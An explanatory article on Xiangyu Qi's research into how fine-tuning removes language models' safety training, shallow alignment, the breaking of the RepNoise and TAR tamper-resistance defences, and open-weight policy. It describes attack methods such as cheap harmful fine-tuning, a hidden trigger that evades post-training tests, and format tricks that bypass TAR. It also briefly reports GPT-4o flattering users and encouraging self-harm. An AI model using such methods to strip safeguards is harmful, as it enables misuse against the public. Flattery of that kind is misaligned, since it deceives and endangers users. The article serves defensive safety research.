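# Xiangyu Qi's research and its role in the open-weight model debate

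## What did Qi and his co-authors find about fine-tuning and safety training?

Xiangyu Qi is a researcher at OpenAI who works on making language models robust, according to his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. While earning his doctorate at Princeton University under Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson, he led several studies of how easily a language model's safety training can be undone.

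Those studies became evidence in a policy argument about whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access through a hosted service. A developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall published weights, as Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026).

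Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which changes the weights. Businesses use it to fit a general model to a particular job. People who have downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it on their own machines. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads data, the developer runs the training, and the customer can then use the changed model without holding the weights.

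Before release, most developers train a model to decline harmful requests, a step called refusal training. Qi's group asked whether that training survives fine-tuning. The answer matters for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open release adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one open model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They sorted the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies into 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and collected 30 harmful requests for each, 330 in all. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

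| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which affect how often the model refuses.

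Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. None of the examples overlapped with the 330 test requests, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general, not just memorised a few bad answers. Developers had used thousands or millions of data points to train the models to refuse such requests.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data poses a different problem, because a company could weaken its model's refusals without noticing. Alpaca and Dolly, for example, are collections of everyday instructions that people use to make models more helpful. The effect of this data was much smaller, though. After training on Alpaca, about a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the top harm score.

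A score of 5 means that the answer broke the usage policy and did what the request asked. It doesn't show whether the answer would help anyone cause harm. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their assessment "somewhat conceptual" and leaving the realism and magnitude of the harm to specialists in each field. They did check that the fine-tuned models kept their general abilities.

Three other groups also removed safety training by fine-tuning in the same autumn: Xianjun Yang and colleagues (*Shadow Alignment*), Qiusi Zhan and colleagues (working on GPT-4), and Pranav Gade and colleagues (*BadLlama*).

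### Why the closed model's failure mattered

The GPT-3.5 Turbo result showed that outsiders could modify a closed model if it had a fine-tuning API. Most policy discussion in 2023 had assumed that they could not modify frontier closed models. Under that assumption, refusal training holds in closed models and fails in open ones, and the whole difference counts as marginal risk of open release. Henderson wrote in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) that the open and closed models lost their safeguards "with similar costs and effort". With ten examples, the closed model did worse than the open one.

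The two cases are still not the same, because a hosted provider sees the training data, chooses the training method and can test the result before serving it. Qi and colleagues tried out defences of this kind and found each of them leaky:

- OpenAI's screening of uploaded data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. The GPT-4 grader flagged all 100, so better screening was possible, but it missed a subtler dataset that also removed refusals.
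- Mixing 100 examples of refusals into the harmful data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still far above the original 1.8%.
- Testing the model after training can miss a hidden trigger. One model scored 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when the trigger was present.

A provider can impose such defences, even imperfect ones, only on a model it hosts. It can also shut down its fine-tuning service. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was restricting self-serve fine-tuning, and from January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start new jobs. According to the software firm Tessl, OpenAI said it was doing this because newer models need less fine-tuning. Meta cannot similarly shut off fine-tuning for the copies of Llama 2 that people already have.

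The percentages in the table are out of date because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now old models, but the basic result has held for every later generation that outsiders have tested. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning stripped the safeguards from the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and from three closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports the same for GPT-4.1.

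The broadest test of open-weight models is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For every model, at least one method pushed harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. *TamperBench* limits the loss of ability because a badly damaged model may comply with everything but be of little use to an attacker.

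The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Google offered hosted fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered it only for older or smaller models. Outsiders have therefore had few chances to repeat the 2023 experiment on the newest closed models.

### Shallow alignment

In 2023 Qi and his co-authors suspected that ten examples could undo so much training because refusal training makes only surface-level changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper one of its three Outstanding Paper awards in 2025.

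A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the answer so far. Qi and his co-authors argue that refusal training changes these probabilities mainly at the first few positions, which they call shallow safety alignment.

To test it they compared base models (before safety training) with their aligned versions (after it), using Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They fed both versions the same harmful answers to the 330 requests and measured, at each position k, the gap

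D(k) = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and π is a model's distribution over the next token. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence between the aligned and base models was large over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards, so the aligned model predicted later tokens much as the base model would.

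Qi and his co-authors also tested base models, which had no safety training, by starting their answers with a stock refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the harmfulness rate dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. The models had already learned from human text to continue a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can take a shortcut by only making the opening phrase likely.

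The arithmetic of the shortcut is simple. The probability of a harmful answer h is

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

and training can drive the product to zero through the first factor while the second stays at 1. Standard methods give little reason to do more. Human writers of training examples do not begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. And a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings from which further training could correct it.

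Such a change is easy to undo because fine-tuning alters a model most where its predictions are furthest from the new data. An aligned model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so the first tokens produce the largest errors and the largest updates. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and token probabilities changed most at the early positions.

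They hypothesize a similar explanation for ordinary data. Aligned models tend to open helpful answers with a set phrase, while many datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch causes large updates at the first tokens, which may disturb the refusal phrases that also occur there. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Llama-2's rate on a dataset of dialogue summaries reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

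### The two remedies

As one remedy, Qi and his co-authors further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on synthetic answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal, so that safety training would affect more than the first few tokens. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. The retrained model's quality on ordinary requests barely fell. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it still gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original.

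The other remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. It multiplies the usual update for each token by a weight

w_t = 2σ( β_t [ log π_aligned − log π_current ] )

where the probabilities are those of the training token at position t and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical and the weight is 1, so training proceeds as normal. As the model drifts from its aligned version towards the new data, the weight shrinks and learning at that position stalls. A large β_t makes it stall sooner, and the authors set β high for the first five tokens and low for the rest. After training on harmful examples Llama-2 then scored 4.6% and Gemma 1.9%. A uniformly strong constraint was also safe, but accuracy on school maths problems collapsed to 2.1%.

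Part of the improvement comes from keeping the first training updates small. Without this step, the constrained Llama-2 scored 29.1% on the harmful examples. On the dialogue summaries, small first updates alone cut the rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, and adding the constraint lowered it only to 3.2%. The constraint therefore seems essential against harmful data, but for some ordinary data most of the benefit may come from the small first updates.

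Qi and colleagues admit that the methods are not a perfect defence and that attackers may adapt. They lacked Meta's original training data, so they could not align a model from scratch and patched a finished one instead. The constraint works only if whoever runs the training uses it. The provider of a fine-tuning API can apply it, but a person with downloaded weights can leave it out, which is why durable safeguards for open models are a separate problem.

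### Later tests of the explanation

Follow-up work has mostly supported the observation about early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces it to a training signal that is concentrated at early positions and fades at later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, ordinary gradient descent produces the pattern.

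But safety training need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training data in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens, with much of the gain late in the answer. In *SAVeR²* (2026), safety training built on a model's step-by-step reasoning made the model differ from its base model throughout the response. The 2024 finding is best read as describing the training methods used at the time.

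"A few tokens deep" describes a model's outputs, and its internals look different. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that internal signals of harmfulness get clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even while the model keeps writing it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning leaves such signals intact but damages the link between them and refusal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits the view that safety training is shallow in selected models and settings, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

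In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) focus on weights rather than tokens. They argue that safety depends heavily on a small number of the directions in which training can move a model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning may begin by moving the weights at right angles to these directions, which looks harmless, but the path curves. If it curves toward the sensitive directions, drift into them grows with the square of training time t. The damage grows with the square of the drift, and therefore as t⁴. That would explain why safety can seem stable and then fail abruptly.

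Their experiments support only part of this. In two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, safety depended on a few steep directions. Overlap with those directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from benign ones under full fine-tuning, but not under LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the weights. The curvature term took too much compute to calculate, so the t⁴ law remains untested. The study also does not measure token positions, and both accounts could be true. Its results are harder to reconcile with *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which finds that alignment makes the safety geometry flatter.

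Springer and colleagues report mixed results, although they call the loss of safety under fine-tuning unavoidable. After full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems, Qwen3's average harm score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on the five-point scale, while Llama-3.2's rose from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama-3.2 scored 1.10, which is no loss. Gemma also changed little in the 2024 experiments, going from 1.8% to 2.0% after fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries that took Llama-2 to 23.4%. *GradShield* (2026) adds that measured safety is very sensitive to small choices in how researchers run the evaluation. Harmful data has broken refusals in model after model, but how much harmless data weakens them depends on the model, the training method and the test.

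## Can safeguards on open-weight models be made to last?

Because developers cannot control how others fine-tune an open-weight model, any lasting protection must be built into the weights. A safeguard is durable, or tamper-resistant, if changing the weights cannot remove it or can do so only with much more effort. In 2024 two research groups published methods for building such safeguards and reported strong results. Qi and his co-authors reran the tests and found that both defences could fail under nearly the same conditions as in the original tests.

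### How RepNoise and TAR work

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the words into long lists of numbers, known as representations, which later layers use to predict the next token. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful material in place and merely steers the model around them. A little fine-tuning can then bring the harmful behaviour back. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy those representations. It trains the model to minimise

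L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the model's prediction error on harmless text, so keeping it low preserves ordinary abilities. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. L_harmful is the prediction error on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase this error. The constants α and β set the weights of the last two terms.

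Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-chat and then fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The largest attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to more than 0.7, while the RepNoise model reached only 0.12 or 0.13. Its general knowledge score fell by one point, and it could still learn harmless tasks. The method gave no protection when the researchers kept it from changing the network's early layers.

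TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, adds a simulated attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to keep weapons-related knowledge out of reach in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first stage is a form of unlearning and resembles RepNoise, since it pushes the representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. In the second stage, the training program repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, checks how much knowledge came back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It minimises

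λ₁ · E[ L_resist(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over many such attacks. L_resist is low if the attacked model still lacks the knowledge, and L_keep is low if the defended model retains its other abilities.

The choice of L_resist mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high prediction error after the attack, the model learned to make the error jump in the first few steps, but the simulated attacker soon brought it back down. Rewarding uncertainty worked better. The attacked model then spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, and the attacker's error stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

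They measured the outcome with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Its questions are proxies for hazardous knowledge and do not ask for it directly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The first version of the paper claimed that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attacks.

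### Repeating the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues first posted their re-evaluation, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, in December 2024 and published it at ICLR in 2025. One co-author, Nicholas Carlini of Google, had earlier helped break ten published methods for detecting inputs designed to fool neural networks.

The group used the defended models, code and data that the original teams had released, and kept the original attack settings. Their main change was to shuffle the training examples. They ran each attack five times, with a different shuffle each time. At two of the three attack strengths tested on RepNoise, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2.

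TAR did no better. The defended model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions before the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once in five tries. Llama 3 had scored about 70% before the unlearning.

The original papers' figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were real results. But a single run is weak evidence of the worst case, and an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the most useful model.

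When Qi and colleagues made another small change, replacing the RepNoise team's training program with a widely used one, the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. They also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test set appeared in the data used for the defence and the attacks. To keep the comparison fair, they left this overlap in place for their main experiments.

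The researchers could see why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced very large updates, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that avoided this instability recovered the knowledge much more reliably, with no noticeable increase in computation. TAR may therefore have protected the model mostly by making it awkward to train, an obstacle that a competent attacker would notice and work around.

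### Averages and worst cases

The first TAR paper's main table gave the mean result over all 28 attacks. Of the biosecurity attacks, 20 were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with one dataset. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and LoRA broke the defence in both teams' experiments.

An invented example shows how an average can hide such a failure. Suppose that 26 of 28 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The mean is

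(26 × 25 + 2 × 60) / 28 = 27.5%

which looks like near-perfect protection. Anyone who tries one of the two successful attacks gets a model that scores 60%. Adding more weak attacks to the list would bring the mean even closer to 25% without making the model any safer.

Qi and colleagues therefore want developers to report the worst result and to state the threat model, meaning which attackers and tools a defence should withstand. They compare this to a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because its limits are explicit, even though a burglar with an hour and better tools may get in. Both original papers did limit their threat model to fine-tuning attacks, and the re-evaluation kept to that limit. An attacker who has the weights can also try other methods, such as deleting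 parts of the network.

### Whether the knowledge was gone

If training has really removed some knowledge from a model, further training on unrelated text should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR this way, and both failed. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its compliance with harmful questions and its ability to answer them. The TAR model's biosecurity score largely recovered after fine-tuning on text covering knowledge that TAR was designed to preserve.

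The researchers could bypass the safeguard on the first released TAR model without fine-tuning. The model scored at chance when they posed the questions in the standard test format, but above 45% when they used Llama 3's normal chat format and read the answers out of the full replies. A revised model from the TAR team fixed this problem but often gave garbled replies to basic biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

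The damage went well beyond biology. Qi and colleagues compared the revised TAR model with the original Llama 3:

| Test | Llama 3, no defence | Revised TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers to the 330 requests from the 2023 study | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The original paper measured the loss of general knowledge but not the collapse in mathematics. The last row shows that a model trained to withhold weapons knowledge became more willing to help with other harmful requests, which is awkward for a safety method. The extra training probably undid some of the original refusal training, much as ordinary fine-tuning does.

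### The case for the defences

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, confirming that results after 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data. They traced their earlier figures to a standard library that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks used orderings already used in the model's defensive training. They also found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which explained the weakness to the chat format.

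They stand by a narrower claim that, with the fault corrected and three seeds for each attack, TAR holds for 500 steps against nearly all of their 26 attacks. Average biosecurity accuracy after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and more than 60% for every rival method they tested. The figure in the abstract is now "hundreds" of steps. TAR improves on earlier defences, but an attacker who can run 500 steps can usually run 1,000.

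Before the re-evaluation, Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged in their own paper that stronger attacks could still defeat RepNoise and that it could fail on harmful questions from a dataset not used in its training. They advised against treating it as a comprehensive defence.

Qi and colleagues credit both methods as early progress and accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. A safeguard that cannot stop a determined attacker might still stop a business from accidentally removing its model's refusals. The re-evaluation concerned worst-case security and does not rule out this more modest use.

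### Newer tests

Hossain and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, *TamperBench*, tested 21 models, five of which had built-in defences. The worst harmfulness score for the released TAR model was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model, on a scale from 0 to 1. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on a difficult knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that gap was because the TAR model often ignored the required answer format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

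They also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models of 8 billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack, which used a short training run and mostly harmless data. After the team tuned its settings, a defence named Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, tuning made little difference, and every defended model scored at least 0.82. This fits the concession by Qi and colleagues, since defences that fail against a serious attacker can still help against a weak one.

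Larger models do not seem to be naturally harder to tamper with. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues raised the harmfulness score to 0.86 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for a Llama model with 70 billion. The same kind of attack had raised the scores of the 8-billion-parameter versions to 0.81 and 0.83, respectively. They did not test defended models at the two larger sizes.

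*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures models throughout an attack instead of only before and after. Every 100 steps, it multiplies a safety score (the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions) by a capability score (average accuracy on three general tests). The final score is the area under the curve of this product. A defence therefore scores higher if it lasts longer, but scores low if the model becomes useless.

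TAR came last of the 11 models. Averaged over the attack, it got 91.7% of the hazardous questions wrong but only 14.4% of the ordinary ones right. Random guessing among four options would get more of both right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. An undefended model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, came first with 0.358. The best defended model scored 0.321, barely above the 0.316 of an undefended Llama of the same size. With only 100 questions per test, such a small gap means little. The measure also favours models that had little knowledge of biology to begin with, so a high rank does not prove that a safeguard works.

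*TamperTest* and *TamperBench* focus on attacks that change a model or its internal workings, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that some defences fail even without fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

RepNoise and TAR try to hide or erase something a finished model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it at all. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from that text and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

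Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could resist in the same study. They also passed the kind of test that RepNoise and TAR had failed, as fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise their biothreat scores. The same fine-tuning quickly undid a rival defence that disrupts a finished model's representations of harmful text. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked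 the knowledge.

The approach has clear limits:

- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies in the prompt. Adding the rival defence helped with this, but no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who already has the text may gain little from the model.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts and less well for general tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to tamper with, probably because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Filtering therefore does not solve the problem of fragile refusals that Qi's group demonstrated in 2023.
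- The models were small and weak for their size, had no training as chatbots, and faced only multiple-choice tests of proxy knowledge. A developer also has to filter before pretraining, so the method cannot repair a model that already exists.

The figure of 10,000 steps comes from the developers' own attacks, and neither *TamperBench* nor *TamperTest* included the filtered models. The TAR episode is a reason for caution. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers put the best methods at several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack than theirs might succeed.

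Even if the figure holds, 10,000 steps takes little computing. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think data would be the greater obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 specialist documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests together cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble something similar, and that truly dangerous material would be harder still to collect. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need. The expense would protect a model only until someone shared a suitable dataset or a retrained copy of the weights, after which other attackers could skip most of the work.

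## What have Qi and his co-authors said about releasing weights?

Whether companies should publish weights depends on how easily safeguards break, what open models are good for, and what attackers could do without them. Qi and his co-authors addressed this question in several texts, and their emphasis changed over time. In 2023 and early 2024, they stressed how similar open and closed models become once customers can fine-tune both. By the end of 2024, they were writing mainly about protections that open models lack, though they also described a possible ban on open models as a loss.

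### The policy brief of January 2024

Henderson, Qi and five colleagues turned their 2023 fine-tuning study into a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024). OpenAI had argued that models like GPT-3.5 are not high-risk if the provider forbids high-risk uses, checks for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. The researchers replied that fine-tuning is at odds with those precautions, and that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered it or had announced plans to.

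From this they concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is about as risky as an open one. They put this claim most strongly in the document meant for policymakers, though the wording varies within it. In some places they wrote that the API brings the closed model's risks "closer" to those of an open model, in others that the two are "similar", and near the end that customisation results in "the same risks". Henderson's November 2023 article for Stanford HAI had gone no further than "closer", and in the original paper Qi and colleagues had noted that closed models "have more options for mitigations".

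Henderson and colleagues concluded that policymakers should focus on overseeing downstream use, sharing information and reducing risk, and worry less about whether a model is open or closed. Some policymakers were then considering export controls on open models. The authors did not reject such controls outright, but they wanted anyone debating them to know that customers could alter most closed models too.

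Their other recommendations apply to both kinds of model. Customers should get a warning that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Policymakers should encourage companies to share their safety measures so that customers can restore them after fine-tuning. Most companies kept these measures private, even when they released the model. Researchers who test models for weaknesses should get guidelines on what to publish and legal protection for responsible work.

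The authors also conceded in the brief that closed models may prove easier to protect in future. But they wrote that this might reduce privacy, because companies might have to scan all their customers' data.

### How well the parity claim holds up

The 2023 study already contained evidence that closed models can be easier to protect. Qi and colleagues added safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows the share of test answers that received the top harm score.

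| Fine-tuning data | No safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| 10 subtler examples that passed screening | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

A company that runs the training can require that safety examples be added. For open models, Qi and colleagues could only suggest that developers build training tools that add them by default. That would help a business that fine-tunes carelessly, but an attacker would switch the default off.

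The host has an advantage, but it isn't secure. When the researchers added only ten safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, the rate was still 72.1%, so the host has to add enough of them for the remedy to work. The hidden-trigger experiment is more worrying because the trigger worked even with 100 safety examples in the training data. An attacker who expects the host to add refusals may be able to design an attack that still works.

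The parity claim seems about right for a fine-tuning service with light oversight, like the one OpenAI ran in 2023. It is too strong for closed models in general, because a host can add checks, improve them later or stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is now doing.

Qi and colleagues looked for something comparable for open models. They suggested that licences could require safety checks, or a particular training method, before anyone releases a fine-tuned version. But they acknowledged that such terms are hard to enforce against adversaries, and concluded that more money should go into safeguards that are difficult to remove. Henderson and other Stanford researchers had already worked on one such safeguard, called a "self-destructing model". In a small test, the model worked well on its intended task, but when an adversary tried to retrain it for a harmful one, it did little better at that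 task than an untrained network.

### Accidents and attackers

In May 2024, Qi was the first of 25 authors on *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "safety" to mean preventing harm that a system might do to the world, and "security" to mean protecting the system from attackers. Safety work has mostly dealt with accidents, and security work with adversaries.

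A safeguard can work against accidents and fail against attackers. Qi and his colleagues say that refusal training and content filters reduce accidental harm, and they object when people cite successful attacks as proof that these measures are worthless. The likelihood of each kind of failure also has to be estimated differently, because most users will never see a fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so every time.

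They also respond to a common objection to this research, that the bomb-making instructions from a model with broken safeguards are too naive to be of practical use. They accept that the present hazard may be moderate, but they argue that a broken safeguard is a security failure in its own right and that studying such failures now helps prepare for more powerful models. This is a good reason to do the research but a weaker reason to restrict the open models of 2024, because it concedes that those models may be only moderately dangerous.

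Seven months later, in the durability paper, Qi and colleagues applied the distinction to open weights. They wrote that most stakeholders want to prevent both accidental and deliberate removal of safeguards but care more about deliberate removal. They reasoned that if a model could help someone cause critical harm, failing to stop misuse means failing to prevent that harm. In a Princeton Engineering article about the work on shallow alignment, Mittal said deeper alignment was a necessary part of stronger defences but not sufficient on its own.

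### Open models as the baseline

The durability paper is best known for breaking two defences, but it also contains the group's fullest discussion of open-weight policy. Qi and colleagues begin by saying that once weights are public, the developer can no longer moderate what people ask, monitor how they use the model or control who has access. The policy brief had played this down. Almost the only protection left is what is built into the weights, and the paper's experiments had shown that to be weak.

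In an appendix, they explain why the problem is still worth solving. The best open models were approaching the best closed ones in ability, so the worst harm possible with either might soon be the same. If so, securing closed models would not reduce the overall risk of misuse, because attackers could use an open one instead. They call this a "strong baseline risk".

Closed models may not stay closed either, because customers can make harmful versions through a fine-tuning API, and thieves could steal the weights and publish them. The authors cite the leak of Windows source code and the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures as evidence that well-guarded digital property does get out. A durable safeguard would therefore help closed developers too, as a last line of defence after a theft. The appendix repeats the brief's parity claim, but as a reason to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights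 rather than a reason not to single out open models.

Developers also faced legal pressure. Some lawyers and researchers argued that a developer could be liable for negligence if its model was too easy to fine-tune for harm, and California's SB 1047, then a recent proposal, reflected a similar view.

None of this led Qi and his co-authors to oppose open release. They describe open-weight models as "critical to the development of safe and beneficial LLMs", because academics and the public can experiment with them. They fear that if safeguards keep failing while models become more capable, governments may heavily regulate or ban open models, which "would be a loss for the research community and the public". Their insistence on strict testing fits this view, because a developer might release a model, or a government might permit its release, based on an exaggerated claim about how durable its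 safeguards are.

### What this means for marginal risk

The term "marginal risk" does not appear in the brief, or in the main text and policy appendix of the durability paper. Both arguments are about marginal risk all the same, and a simple model shows how they fit together. Let H_open be the greatest harm an attacker could do with open models, and H_other the greatest harm possible with closed models and existing technology. If attackers choose whatever works best, then

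total risk = max(H_open, H_other)

marginal risk of open release = max(H_open, H_other) − H_other

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both are 8. The marginal risk is then zero, which is the strongest form of the parity claim. If developers secure their closed models so well that H_other falls to 3, the total is still 8, as noted in the appendix. But the marginal risk of open release rises from 0 to 5, even though the open models have not changed. Better security for closed models therefore strengthens the case against releasing open ones. But if an open model that scores 8 is already in circulation, releasing another that scores 8 adds no marginal risk.

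The model is crude because it ignores how many people could carry out an attack and what it would cost them. The evidence is also incomplete, because Qi's experiments measured compliance with harmful requests rather than H, and equal compliance does not necessarily mean equal risk.

### Henderson's position in 2026

Henderson, but not Qi, later co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Frank Rudzicz, who helped develop RepNoise. The paper emphasises how open models differ from closed ones, whereas the 2024 brief emphasised their similarities. Open models have a larger attack surface, users can easily disable any filter that runs outside the model, and nobody can reliably withdraw a released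 copy.

They illustrate the last point with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard designed to be durable, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning a serious burden. Even that may not be possible, since thousands of training steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

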